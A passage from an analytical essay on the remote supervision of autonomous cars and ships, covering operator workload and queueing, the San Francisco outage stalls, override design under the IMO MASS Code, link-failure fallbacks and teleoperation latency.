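The text message influenced people more than anything else. They intervened in 92 per cent of cases when the vehicle asked for help and left it alone in 94 per cent of cases when it did not, although some of the vehicles that did not ask were stuck. Automation bias may have contributed to this. A remote operations centre should not rely on its staff to catch every vehicle that fails to request help.

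Bogg and Birrell suggest that a vehicle should confirm when it is performing as expected and send no message when it is uncertain. This could encourage operators to look for themselves, but silence could also mean that the connection has failed. A message reporting uncertainty would avoid this confusion.

### What the companies told Senator Markey

On 3 February 2026, Markey sent 14 questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. In one, he asked how often the vehicles used remote assistance and what proportion of the sessions changed the vehicle's plan. All seven companies refused to give the frequency. Waymo called the data a trade secret, and May Mobility argued that the companies' figures are not comparable and could be misleading. Aurora said only that the frequency varies.

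Waymo disclosed that about 70 operators were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one operator for every 43 vehicles, although it called operator-to-vehicle ratios confidential in the same letter. The ratio has probably changed since then. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that a November recall covered about 4,500 Waymo robotaxis.

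Waymo can use one operator for every 43 vehicles because its operators only answer requests. They could not watch that many vehicles at once; participants in Bogg and Birrell's study monitored at most nine. The safety of the ratio therefore depends on how many requests arrive and how long each takes.

The published figures do little to narrow down how many requests Waymo's operators answer per trip. Seventy operators working around the clock could answer about 706,000 requests a week if each took one minute. Waymo provided more than 400,000 paid trips a week, so its operators could have answered anywhere from almost none to nearly two requests per trip.

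Waymo argues that the number of requests is not material to judging how well its software performs, because the cars resolve most of them alone. That is a fair objection to measuring autonomy by the raw count, especially since some requests only concern a dirty seat. The share of sessions that change the vehicle's plan would avoid much of this problem, but Waymo withheld that figure too. Senator Markey's office says he has asked NHTSA to investigate and is working on legislation.

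### A queue with 70 operators and 3,000 vehicles

The number of operators a fleet needs is the number of requests per hour multiplied by the hours each takes to answer. If all 3,000 vehicles are on the road and each sends one request every two hours, the fleet produces 1,500 requests an hour. At 60 seconds per request, answering them takes 1,500 minutes, or the full time of 25 operators. With 70 on duty, each is busy about 36 per cent of the time and requests rarely have to wait.

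Now suppose that something unusual affects the whole fleet and each vehicle sends four requests an hour. The operators receive 12,000 requests an hour but can answer only 4,200, so the backlog grows by 7,800 an hour. The company would need 200 operators to keep up.

| Requests per vehicle per hour | Time per request | Operators needed | With 70 on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 seconds | 25 | Plenty of spare capacity |
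| 0.5 | 180 seconds | 75 | Backlog grows by 100 an hour |
| 1.4 | 60 seconds | 70 | No spare capacity |
| 4 | 60 seconds | 200 | Backlog grows by 7,800 an hour at first |

If an emergency makes each request take three times as long, as in the row with 180-second requests, 70 operators can't keep up even when requests arrive at the ordinary rate.

The backlog of 7,800 an hour can't last, because there are only 3,000 vehicles. If each stops while it waits and sends no further requests, fewer vehicles remain to join the queue. With B vehicles waiting or receiving help, the backlog changes at this rate:

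dB/dt = 4(3,000 − B) − 4,200 = 7,800 − 4B

More than 1,200 vehicles are stuck within the first 15 minutes, and the queue stops growing at 1,950, nearly two thirds of the fleet. A vehicle then waits about 27 minutes for a one-minute answer. If the company answers requests in the order they arrive, a car blocking an ambulance waits as long as one that is in nobody's way.

These figures illustrate how a queue behaves and are not an estimate of Waymo's workload. Some vehicles are always parked or charging, and the cars withdraw many requests themselves. If the cars resolved 80 per cent of the 12,000 requests before an operator picked them up, the rest would need only 40 operators. But each of the 70 operators may handle only the tasks they are certified for, so a company could run out of people for one type of request while others had nothing to do.

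### The San Francisco power cut

The power cut of 20 December 2025 caused such a surge. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Chinmay Jain, a director of product at Waymo, testified that the cars coped early in the outage. As it continued into the evening, the cars met more dark traffic lights and sent more confirmation checks, until the requests overloaded the operators.

The scale of the disruption took months to emerge. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in January a Waymo representative told California's utilities regulator about a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles. Wang's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that officials at a city hearing on 2 March cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least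 two minutes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it may have counted each stoppage as a separate car, when one car can stop several times.

SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the electrical substation fire that had caused the outage. The surge in requests slowed both the company's efforts to clear blocked roads and the telephone line that emergency services used to report them. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, city dispatchers called the line 31 times, and emergency staff once waited 53 minutes on hold.

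In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, considered three possible causes of the jams. The outage might have cut the wireless link to the cars, the cars might have rejected all the advice they received, or Waymo might have managed the queue of requests badly. He pointed out that sorting and assigning requests poorly can cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone. Waymo's account, which Smith added later, supports the view that the queue was overloaded but doesn't establish how much of the delay came from the way the company managed it.

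Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution during its early deployment and that they worked during smaller outages. The workload from such checks grows with the number of cars and the number of dark traffic signals they meet. Waymo is now giving its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross intersections more decisively.

The MASS Code's principle of one alert per situation suggests a similar solution. If five cars are at the same junction and its signal is off, one operator could confirm the outage for all of them, and each car would still check for traffic before crossing. A shared answer saves a lot of time but also spreads any mistake to every car that receives it, so it should cover a limited area and expire.

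Waymo told the hearing that it had also created a system for prioritising problems. A car in the way of an ambulance clearly comes first. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, which complicates the order, because helping a car in the middle of a line achieves nothing until the one in front moves. The company declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

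### When nobody answers

For the car in Austin, staying stopped was the right default if nobody answered. The law required it to wait, and a long delay would at worst have annoyed the drivers behind it. At a dark junction in San Francisco, the same default blocked the road. A company therefore has to choose the default separately for each type of request, by comparing the harm from waiting with the harm from going ahead without help.

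Letting the car proceed if nobody answers within, say, 30 seconds may be reasonable for a confirmation check that almost never changes the outcome. But requests pile up when conditions are unusual, which is also when the software is most likely to be wrong, so the rule would remove the human check when it was most useful. To decide whether to adopt such a rule, a company needs to know how often operators' answers change what the cars do. That is one of the figures Markey asked for, and without it outsiders can't judge whether Waymo was right to let its cars cross more decisively.

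If going ahead is too risky, the car should at least wait somewhere harmless. Smith argues that the definition of a minimal risk condition should set a minimum standard, so that a car can't meet it by pausing in an active lane where a human driver would not. If the software detects a 20-minute queue for help, the car can also pull over before the junction and request help from the kerb.

A company can also reduce the load on its operators. Zoox monitors how busy its operators are and can take robotaxis out of service, bring in more staff or transfer sessions to another centre. During the outage, Waymo suspended its service, directed its cars to park and brought them back to depots in waves.

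Ships need more defaults than cars because a ship has to manoeuvre even to wait. If the cargo ship gets no reply about the ferry, it should turn anyway as long as the water is deep enough, since leaving its corridor is a smaller risk than a collision. In open water with no traffic, it could slow down and ask again. The MASS Code recommends an alert when a ship enters a fallback state or detects that it needs to, and another if it leaves its operational envelope and can't reach a fallback state. The Code's definition of a fallback response includes staying safely in that state and eventually recovering from it, so an operator has to attend to the ship again even after the default has worked.

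If operators can't get a vehicle moving remotely, someone has to go to it. Motional, for example, may send field staff. In San Francisco, people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times during the outage, and emergency workers removed at least two of them. City officials told the hearing that this was not their job, and Waymo's representatives agreed.

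## Overriding the system and starting corrective action

An operator needs an override when the system has not detected a problem and so has not requested help, or when its plan looks dangerous. In IMO's MASS Code, "override" also covers taking control from a person, for example when a crew member takes the ship back from an operator ashore.

### From a veto to a full takeover

The mildest intervention is a veto, which cancels one decision and leaves everything else to the software. Suppose the coastal cargo ship plans a turn to port that would keep it in the ferry's path, and the operator rejects it. The operator first needs to know what the ship will do instead. If it holds its course, it will still be heading for a collision. The software may also propose the same turn again ten seconds later, since nothing in its data has changed.

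The operator can go further and change a limit or a route, for example by reducing the speed to 8 knots or ordering the ship to stay half a mile from the ferry. The software still steers, so the operator has to know whether it can satisfy the new limit and the old ones together. A ship can't always keep half a mile from a ferry and stay inside a corridor 600 metres wide. A slower ship also responds less to its rudder. If the operator forgets to remove a limit, it stays in force after the danger has passed. Under the MASS Code, the master should verify and approve any change to the voyage plan before the navigation system uses it. This procedure is better suited to planning a detour around an island than to avoiding a ferry one mile away, when there is less time.

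When the operator commands a fallback state, such as anchoring or holding position, the software chooses how to reach it. The operator has to know which fallback states the ship can reach from where it is. Anchoring doesn't work in very deep water and can damage a cable on the seabed, and holding position requires working engines. If the operator gives the command because the position sensor has failed, a fallback that relies on the same sensor will fail too.

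A stop command leaves fewer decisions to the software. Before stopping a car, the operator should know where it will come to rest and what is close behind it, because the car could obey the command by stopping somewhere dangerous, such as on a level crossing. The stop command also has to be separate from the fallback state. The Cruise robotaxi harmed the trapped pedestrian by pulling over, which was its fallback manoeuvre. An operator who had seen the pedestrian would have needed a command to keep the car still.

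In a full takeover, the operator steers and sets the speed, so they need to know the vessel's speed, rate of turn, rudder angle and engine setting, and which automatic functions are still running. *Exploration of safety risks in remote controlled sailing* (Schipper and Hijdra, 2025) examines such transfers of control for the Dutch waterways authority. It recommends making planned transfers on a straight stretch of water without traffic, bridges or locks, with the propulsion at zero and the vessel hardly turning. It also recommends that an extra person keep a lookout, because checking the equipment distracts both operators from navigating. In an emergency, the operator has to take over without any of these conditions.

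The choice between correcting the software and taking over depends mainly on whether the software still has an accurate picture of the scene. If the cargo ship's software has detected the ferry, the operator can veto the turn to port and order one to starboard, and the software will keep avoiding other traffic. If it has missed the ferry, the operator has to take over, because an order to stay half a mile away applies only to ships the software has detected.

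### The steps of an override

The ship must first check that the command is genuine. Under the MASS Code, data should come from authorised and authenticated sources. A company can do most of this checking at the start of a watch by verifying the operator's identity and linking that operator to particular ships. Each command can then automatically carry proof of who sent it, so the operator doesn't have to type a password when another vessel is close. A time stamp and a serial number let the ship reject a command that arrives late or that somebody has recorded and resent.

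Only one place may control the ship at a time, so both the ship and the remote operations centre should clearly show which one has control. A second operator who sees a danger must take control from the first before doing anything else. On the inland vessels that Schipper and Hijdra studied, the boatmaster on board remains responsible and can take back control at any time. A planned changeover needs action at both ends, so that nobody triggers it by accident, but Schipper and Hijdra also recommend an emergency button in the wheelhouse that ends remote control at once.

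The software then has to release the controls. If a track pilot (a system that keeps the vessel on a set line) is still running, it will treat the operator's turn as an error and steer back. The operator's controls should also start from the actual rudder angle and engine setting, or the rudder will swing to match the joystick's position.

The operator needs confirmation that the command reached the ship, that the rudder moved and that the heading is changing. A single green light can't convey all of this. If the rudder has jammed, the ship will still hit the ferry even though it received the command.

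Designers are most likely to neglect the return of control. The cargo ship left its planned track while the operator was steering, so software that resumes the old plan may turn it straight back towards the ferry. The software should plan again from the ship's present position and show the operator the new plan before taking over. A person who takes over from the operator has a similar problem. Schipper and Hijdra observed that when a remote operator transmitted over the vessel's own radio, nobody in the wheelhouse could hear it. A boatmaster who pressed the emergency button might therefore not know that the operator had just agreed with another vessel on which side to pass.

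### What MASS Code 16.5 asks for

Under paragraph 16.5, a person should be able to override an autonomous or remote navigation system from any location that can control navigation. The means of override should be "simple to operate, independent of the systems that they control", and should let the person take control immediately.

A command three menus deep is not simple enough, but a lever or a button with a guard against accidental presses would be. Under the wording on location, a colleague whose screen only displays the ship can't override the system and has to alert someone who can.

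Independence is the most important of the three conditions. Suppose a stop command goes to the navigation computer, which checks it against the traffic it has detected and then sends an order to the engine. If the computer has frozen, the command waits in a queue. If the software has lost track of the ferry, it may reject the stop as unnecessary. If a bug corrupts the computer's engine orders, it will corrupt this one too. In each case, the fault that made the override necessary also disables it.

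With an independent override, the ship's receiver would pass the command to a separate, much simpler controller, which would disconnect the navigation computer from the rudder and engine and carry out the operator's commands directly. An inspector could test this by deliberately freezing the navigation computer and checking whether the ship still responds to commands.

Even this override shares the rudder, the engine and the electrical supply with the software, and an operator ashore also depends on the data link. Paragraph 16.5 doesn't cover these dependencies, but other parts of the Code partly do. Under these, the data link should keep its capacity after any single failure, and there should be another way to operate the ship safely if the navigation system fails. The operator may also lack independent evidence that the software is wrong, and would then not use the override even if it worked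 perfectly.

### How literally to take "at any time"

No remote system can let its operator start corrective action at every moment. If, for example, a mobile connection works 99.9 per cent of the time, a vehicle in constant use is out of reach for nearly nine hours a year. In a fleet of 3,000 such vehicles, about three are out of reach at any moment.

Sometimes the operator's command should not work. The MASS Code calls for measures that stop anyone from activating machinery remotely while authorised people are working on it. A ship should also ignore its remote operations centre if an intruder has taken control there.

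The rules use "at any time" more carefully than summaries of them suggest. Paragraph 10.7 of the Code applies the phrase to checking what the system is doing, while its wording on overrides allows for a short wait. The German Road Traffic Act, as the Library of Congress (2021) summarises it, applies the phrase to deactivating the vehicle, which is much easier to guarantee than steering it.

A workable version of the requirement would be that the system never ignores a valid command because it is busy or because its own assessment differs, except in cases the company lists in advance. For each exception, such as a lost link, the company should say what protects people instead. This requirement doesn't ensure that anyone is watching or that the command takes effect soon enough.

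### Should the system be able to refuse?

Waymo, Tesla and German law differ in how much control they give remote operators. Waymo's operators only give advice, which the car does not have to follow. Tesla's operators can drive the car themselves, but only at up to 10 mph and as a last resort, which a company letter quoted by Futurism calls the "final escalation maneuver". Neither company's design lets a remote operator steer a car away from danger at normal road speed.

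German law divides the question: the vehicle must refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger people, but it may not refuse deactivation.

The main argument for an absolute override is that people need it when the software is wrong, and the software would then block the override because of the same error. An absolute override also gives the person responsible for the system the power to control it. Under the MASS Code, a human master is responsible for the ship, and the company's safety management should maintain the master's overriding authority. A master doesn't really have that authority if the navigation computer can reject the master's orders. An override path without a safety check also has fewer parts that can fail.

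The first argument for letting the vehicle refuse a command is that the operator sees less than the vehicle's sensors record, and sees it later. In the case Waymo cites, the car waited for a cyclist who was about to enter the path the operator had proposed. Operators also make mistakes. In January 2024, an operator's incorrect command led a Waymo car through a red light. The command may also come from an intruder.

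Both arguments describe real cases, so the dispute depends on how often the software is right when it and the operator disagree. As an illustration, suppose operators give 1,000 routine commands, of which 20 are dangerous. The software blocks 18 of the dangerous commands and wrongly blocks 10 safe ones. This is worthwhile, because the wrong refusals mostly cause delays. Suppose operators also give 20 commands because the software has misread the scene. Nineteen are correct, but the software blocks 15 of those because it is still misreading the scene. The company records 25 wrong refusals in 1,020 commands, or about 2.5 per cent, which looks excellent. But in the cases that overrides exist for, the software blocked about four in five correct commands.

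For road vehicles, the German division seems broadly right. Stopping usually does less harm than a wrong movement, so the vehicle should always obey a command to stop. It may check a command to move, provided that it shows the operator why it rejected the command and that the check doesn't depend entirely on the software that may be at fault. A short-range sensor on the bumper could provide such a check. A speed cap like Tesla's can also limit the harm from a mistake, since a car at 10 mph has one ninth of the kinetic energy it has at 30 mph. The five collisions after remote takeovers suggest that a cap makes mistakes less serious but doesn't prevent them.

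The same division suits ships less well, because stopping may be dangerous. IMO's approach, which leaves the final decision to a person, makes more sense for ships, since there are usually minutes to act and the master is responsible for the vessel.

### Stopping, holding position and landing

Even for a car, stopping can cause harm. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (Brettin, Braun and colleagues, 2025) simulates what happens behind a remotely driven car that loses its connection and brakes to a standstill. The simulation used about 186,000 starting scenes from drone recordings of a straight city street, each with one vehicle following another. The front car braked at 3.41 metres per second squared, which is firm but well short of the maximum. The driver behind reacted after a fixed delay and braked just as hard. In a second test, the front car braked half as hard.

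| Following driver's reaction time | Scenes ending in a collision, firm braking | Scenes ending in a collision, braking half as hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 8% | 1% |
| 1.5 seconds | 27% | 6% |
| 2 seconds | 49% | 19% |
| 2.5 seconds | 65% | 37% |

A second model of the driver, built to imitate ordinary car-following, produced even more collisions, in up to 86 per cent of starting scenes. These figures aren't estimates of how often such cars will crash, because many scenes are consecutive frames of the same two vehicles and the simulation doesn't account for how rarely a connection fails with somebody close behind. Brettin and colleagues present the simulation as evidence that the danger is plausible. The driver behind can see a red light or a child in the road but not a lost connection, and so has no reason to expect the stop. The same applies when a remote operator stops a car because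 of something the driver behind can't see.

Gentler braking helps for a reason that is easy to calculate. If two cars travel at speed v, both brake at rate a, and the second driver reacts after time τ, the gap between them has to be at least:

vτ = 13.9 × 2 = 28 metres

at 50 km/h with a reaction time of two seconds. If the front car brakes half as hard, the necessary gap falls to:

aτ² / 2 = 3.41 × 2² / 2 = 7 metres

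But the front car's stopping distance doubles from 28 to 57 metres, and nobody is watching the road ahead once the connection is lost. Changing the braking rate therefore only moves the risk from behind the car to in front of it. To reduce both risks, the car has to detect what is around it.

A ship may have to keep operating to stay safe, so the MASS Code defines several states instead of a single "stopped" state. If the cargo ship's forward camera fails but the ship can continue within its operational envelope, it is in a degraded state and may carry on. If fog then takes it outside the envelope, it should enter a predefined fallback state, such as holding position. If it can't enter that state, it is in an unsafe state and the company should start its contingency plan, perhaps by sending a tug.

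Under the Code, the company should also define in advance how the ship enters and leaves a fallback state, and be able to test both. The state should not create an intolerable risk, and the risk assessment may call for more than one independent fallback state to be available at all times in normal operation. The anchor should work remotely or by itself during a fallback state. Holding position uses power, so the electrical supply has to sustain it, and the operator still has to consider how many hours the ship can stay in the fallback state.

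An operator has fewer options with an aircraft because it eventually has to land. A multirotor drone can hover until its battery runs low, but a fixed-wing drone has to keep moving. The operator needs to know how long the aircraft can stay up and where it can come down without hitting anyone. Cutting the motors is the closest thing to an emergency stop, but it makes the aircraft fall on whatever is below.

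### When the link fails

A vehicle usually detects a lost link when a regular signal stops arriving. If the operations centre sends a signal every tenth of a second, the vehicle might treat the link as lost after missing five, or half a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres. A shorter limit would produce more false alarms, each of which could mean an unnecessary stop in traffic, but a longer one would leave the car without a driver for longer. A ship in open water could wait much longer than a car.

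Links also fail partially. The video may freeze while commands still get through, and because the vehicle still receives its regular signal, it detects no fault. The operations centre has to check the link from its own end. Under the MASS Code, the company should measure the connection against stated requirements for each phase of the voyage, and rank the data so that the most important gets through first when capacity falls. The Code doesn't specify how poor the connection must be before a ship enters a fallback state.

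Schipper and Hijdra suggest three independent data channels, with at least two available at all times. Two channels together should be able to carry everything, and one alone should carry the vessel's position, speed, rate of turn and radar picture, as well as the controls for steering and propulsion. That is enough to keep the vessel safe for a short time, but the remote operation should end when only one channel is left.

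What the vehicle can do alone depends on why a person was controlling it. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes a driverless car that reaches roadworks it can't handle. A remote operator starts guiding it through, but the connection fails halfway. The operator can no longer control the car, and its software is outside its operational design domain, so nothing in the system can bring it to a safe stop. The car might hit a construction worker, or brake so hard that the vehicle behind runs into it.

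Brettin, Salem and colleagues argue that nobody can guarantee a good enough network connection for remote operation, although companies commonly use network quality to decide where to allow it. They would allow it only where the vehicle has a dedicated system that can bring it to a minimal risk condition by itself. They also argue that a manoeuvre made without analysing the surroundings shouldn't be called "minimal risk". One objection is that a car must understand roadworks to stop safely inside them, which was the original difficulty. But finding a safe place to stop is easier than finding a way through, so the proposal still seems workable. It would exclude remote driving of ordinary cars that have no such system.

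Researchers in Munich proposed a "free corridor" as an alternative. The operator's screen shows the path the car would follow if the link failed, and the operator keeps that path clear at all times. In their simulation paper, Brettin and colleagues point out that a long corridor may be impossible to keep clear in narrow streets, while a short one requires hard braking. A pedestrian could also step into the corridor after the link has failed, and the corridor doesn't protect the driver behind.

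The law has not settled what the fallback must achieve. According to the same paper, Germany's ordinance on remote driving requires a system for minimal risk manoeuvres that goes beyond automatic emergency braking, but doesn't specify what the system must be able to do. In Britain, the Law Commission recognised that a car stopping in its lane might be hit from behind, and left it to the company to show that its system is safe enough.

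When the link returns, the vehicle should discard any waiting commands and stay in its fallback state until an operator has looked at the scene, because the situation may have changed while the link was down.

### Why Dutch inland vessels still need someone in the wheelhouse

Schipper and Hijdra concluded that remote control on Dutch inland waters is not yet safe with an empty wheelhouse. If every data channel fails, the vessel will probably still be moving forward and may be turning. Unless the vessel can switch automatically to a mode that keeps it safe, someone who can navigate safely at least until the boatmaster arrives must be in the wheelhouse throughout.

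Schipper and Hijdra assume that a boatmaster elsewhere on board would need at least three minutes to reach the wheelhouse, understand the situation and take control. At 12 km/h, a vessel covers 600 metres in that time. If it was turning at only 5 degrees a minute when the link failed and keeps turning, it will be about 50 metres off its line in less than two and a half minutes, and in a canal it will have hit the bank by then. A track pilot would keep the vessel on its line, but Schipper and Hijdra accept this as a fallback only if the system can also detect and avoid other vessels, bridges and obstacles.

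They recommend that the remote operator not be able to end remote control instantly unless the vessel has a safe automatic mode. The operator should instead be able to call the boatmaster at the press of a button, and should keep navigating until somebody in the wheelhouse takes over. This seems to contradict the idea that an operator should be able to act at any time, but it makes sense because giving up control of a moving vessel is not a corrective action, and the operator can still steer and slow the vessel.

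The study rests on task analysis, observation, expert opinion and operating data from one supplier, and the three-minute figure is an assumption. The data showed several planned changeovers with no sign of an emergency, so they provide little evidence about sudden failures. Schipper and Hijdra accept that a company could prove its connection is reliable enough. Until one does, their finding removes much of the saving expected from remote control. A ship on a wide stretch of open sea would have more room for error, but it is in a comparable position when it enters a harbour.

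### Misuse of the override channel

Any channel that lets an operator take over a ship would let an intruder with access do the same. An employee could also misuse it or send a command to the wrong vehicle by mistake. The stronger and simpler the override, the more damage an intruder or employee could do, so security is in tension with the simplicity and immediacy set out in paragraph 16.5.

Under the MASS Code, a company should be able to detect a security breach at a remote operations centre early, and should have a separate mechanism for isolating the centre and shutting down its communications and control. The ship should then enter a fallback state or be controlled from elsewhere, possibly from on board, and should reconnect only after the company has confirmed that the centre is secure. The mechanism needs to be separate, like an independent stop command, because an intruder who controls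 the centre's computers could otherwise block the shutdown.

Germany's Road Traffic Act requires a driverless vehicle to enter its fallback state if its radio link breaks or if somebody gains unauthorised access to it. This protects against hijacking, but someone who can only disrupt the link can still make vehicles stop at a time and place of their choosing, perhaps many at once. A company should therefore judge its fallback state by the worst moment at which it could occur, such as when a car is in a tunnel or a ship is in a narrow channel.

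Limits on the override reduce the harm an intruder can do. An intruder posing as an operator with an absolute override could steer a vehicle into a crowd. At Waymo, the intruder could give bad advice, but the software might reject it. This is the best argument for letting road vehicles refuse some commands. A company can also limit each operator's authority to their assigned vehicles and require a second person to approve any command sent to a whole fleet. An emergency stop for one vehicle should not need a second approval, because the delay would be more dangerous than the misuse that approval would prevent.

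## Whether an intervention can arrive in time

An override that works perfectly still fails if it takes effect too late. An intervention can prevent harm only if:

N + A + D + L + E < H

The clock starts when the danger first appears in the vehicle's sensor data, and each letter stands for a length of time:

- N is the time until the operator notices the danger. Testers can measure it with eye tracking or from the log of acknowledged alerts, although people sometimes acknowledge alerts without reading them.
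- A is the time the operator takes to build situational awareness. Testers can show people recordings of different lengths and find out how much they have to see before they can describe the scene correctly.
- D is the time to decide what to do. It is hard to separate from A, so testers may simply time the operator from the alert to the first correct command.
- L is the delay on the link in both directions, from an event at the vehicle to the operator's screen and from the operator's controls back to the vehicle's wheels or rudder.
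- E is the lead the vehicle needs, meaning how long before the moment of harm it has to start braking or turning. A braking test or a sea trial gives this figure.
- H is the time until harm if nobody acts, which is usually the distance divided by the closing speed.

A company needs to know how often the total exceeds the time available, because an average can hide the slowest cases, as with waiting times for requests.

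### The delay on the link

Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, measured the delay in both directions on a research car in Luxembourg. They fixed motion sensors to the operator's steering wheel and to the car's. When the car's wheel began to turn, a light came on in front of its camera, and a sensor on the operator's screen registered the light. Satellite signals kept the clocks at both ends in step. Over a commercial 5G network, the whole loop took about 500 milliseconds:

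| Stage | Average delay |
|---|---|
| Camera captures the image and passes it on | about 120 ms |
| Car's computer prepares the image for sending | 39 ms |
| Network carries the image to the operator | 15 ms |
| Operator's computer processes the image | 11 ms |
| Screen refreshes | 8 ms |
| Operator's steering wheel registers the movement | 5 ms |
| Computers at both ends process the command | 20 ms |
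| Network carries the command to the car | 10 ms |
| Car's steering responds | about 270 ms |

The network accounts for only about 25 of the 500 milliseconds, so a faster camera and steering motor could reduce this car's delay much more than a perfect network would. The median delay was 516 milliseconds on 4G and 498 on 5G.

The car was parked and the operator sat in a nearby building, so the trial did not test the connection as a moving car passes from one mast to another. Provost and colleagues also estimated the two largest delays by subtraction. Their earlier equipment registered movement only when a magnet on the wheel passed a fixed sensor, so it put the command half of the loop at nearly 800 milliseconds, compared with about 310 in the new test. A latency figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured.

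Many published latency figures cover only the delay from camera to screen. In *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*, Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues (2025) measured an average camera-to-screen delay of 202 milliseconds and judged remote driving safe below 20 km/h. At that speed, a car travels 1.1 metres in 202 milliseconds, but 2.8 metres in the 500 milliseconds that the whole loop takes. At 50 km/h, it travels 4.2 metres in 300 milliseconds and almost 7 metres in 500.

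Cauchi, Solida and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis*, found a similar pattern in Modena, Italy. The 5G network added about 18 to 20 milliseconds, while the camera-to-screen delay in the laboratory was 150 to 160. They give 100 to 150 milliseconds as the usual target for remote driving, so the equipment exceeded it before the mobile network added anything. (The laboratory test used a different method of video compression from the road trial, so the two figures don't add up exactly.)

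A car in Modena sent each packet of video both over 5G and through roadside radio units. Cauchi and colleagues report that 96.7 per cent of packets arrived sooner by the roadside route, which worked only near the units. They recommend using both routes.

The limits that engineers quote for tolerable delay come from varied sources. Provost and colleagues cite a study of multiplayer computer games in which performance started to suffer at 100 milliseconds and became unacceptable at 500. They also cite a review of remotely operated robots that recommended a maximum of 170 milliseconds. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and says that neither research nor a federal standard has set a limit for remote assistance.

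The robotaxi companies reported quite different one-way delays to the senator. May Mobility reported 100 to 140 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500, and Nuro reported 200. Motional reported 300 milliseconds from the vehicle to the operator and 80 in the other direction. Zoox reported a worst case of 333 milliseconds. Waymo reported medians of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad.

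These differences matter mainly in remote driving. Tesla, the only one of the seven companies whose operators sometimes drive, gave neither an average nor a worst-case latency. If its loop took 500 milliseconds, a car at Tesla's 10 mph limit would travel about 2.2 metres before it responded to something new in its path.

### Picture quality against delay

A sharper picture contains more data, so it takes longer to send. Provost and colleagues calculated the 15 milliseconds in the table by dividing the size of an average compressed image by the measured data rate. Their largest images were about 2.4 times that size and would take 36 milliseconds to send.

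The delay grows with every image if images take longer to send than to capture. The car in Luxembourg produced an image every 30 milliseconds. If a designer doubled the picture's width and height, each image would contain about four times as much data and take 60 milliseconds to send at the same data rate. After 10 seconds, the operator would be looking at a scene 5 seconds old. The software can prevent this by dropping images, which makes movement look jerky, or by compressing them harder, which can blur a distant pedestrian into the background.

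The choice of compression involves a similar trade-off. Motion JPEG, which Cauchi and colleagues used on the road, compresses each image separately. H.264, which they used in the laboratory, mostly sends the changes from one image to the next. This needs less data for the same quality, but a lost packet can spoil several images in a row.

A designer can also hold images back briefly and show them at regular intervals. This increases the average delay but makes the delay vary less. Cauchi and colleagues cite earlier work in which remote drivers coped better with a small, steady delay than with a highly variable one. A person can learn to steer slightly early if the delay is always 200 milliseconds, but not if it jumps between 100 and 400.

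Remote drivers therefore need a fresh, steady picture more than a very sharp one.

### Chapter 17 of the MASS Code

Chapter 17 of IMO's MASS Code covers the connection between a ship and its remote operations centre. The connection should be good enough for effective monitoring or control, taking account of bandwidth, data integrity, reliability, resilience and network latency. The company should also allow for weather and sea conditions that limit the connection, and use its risk assessment to decide how much backup the connection needs. Other provisions cover single failures, data priorities and requirements for each phase of the voyage.

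The chapter sets no maximum delay. That is sensible for a code covering everything from harbour manoeuvres to ocean crossings, but the company then has to propose a figure and defend it. The chapter also mentions only *network* latency. In Luxembourg, network latency was a twentieth of the total delay, so a ship could have an excellent network and still respond slowly because of its camera or its rudder. A company would do better to set a limit on the total delay.

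The company could derive that limit from the inequality. A signal relayed by a geostationary satellite, about 36,000 kilometres up, takes roughly a quarter of a second to reach the shore. Two ships closing at 20 knots get 2.5 metres nearer in that time, which makes no difference in open water. The same delay could matter to an operator bringing the ship alongside a quay with a joystick. The company might accept a loop of five seconds in open water and half a second for berthing (illustrative figures), and leave berthing to the software or to people on the spot if the link is too slow.

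Chapter 17, like the provision on overriding the navigation system, is in the part of the Code that a flag state may agree to waive.

### How long it takes to understand the scene

The operator usually adds much more delay than the communication link. Lu and colleagues (2017) showed people videos of a three-lane road and asked them to reproduce the positions of the cars around them. People needed between 7 and 20 seconds of video to do this well, and 20 seconds or more to judge the other cars' speeds relative to their own.

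Drivers inside an automated car can take over sooner. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) found that they took about 3 seconds on average on the road, and Mok and colleagues (2017) found that drivers who had been playing on a tablet needed 5 to 8 seconds. Unlike a remote operator who joins after an alert, these drivers could feel the car move and had probably noticed some of the traffic without trying.

In field trials with semi-autonomous vehicles, Scholtz and colleagues (2004) measured how long remote operators took to understand the situation after a vehicle asked for help. Operators took about 29 seconds on average when the vehicle reported that its plan had failed, for instance because the ground was too rough, and 162 seconds when it could not specify the problem.

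The equipment is now more than 20 years old, and operators with modern displays should be faster. The difference between the two averages is probably a better guide to performance today than either average alone. Naming the cause saved more than two minutes, and no improvement to the data link could save that much time. Even so, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 400 metres in 29 seconds.

### Attention when little happens

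An operator who is already watching can avoid much of this delay, but people are poor at watching for something that almost never happens. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed submarines. He asked people to watch a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps and to report when it occasionally jumped twice as far. They missed about one jump in six during the first half-hour and about one in four afterwards.

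The task was duller than watching a ship's radar and camera pictures, so the exact rates don't apply to that work. But his observers knew to expect several jumps every half-hour, whereas a remote supervisor might go weeks without seeing a serious failure.

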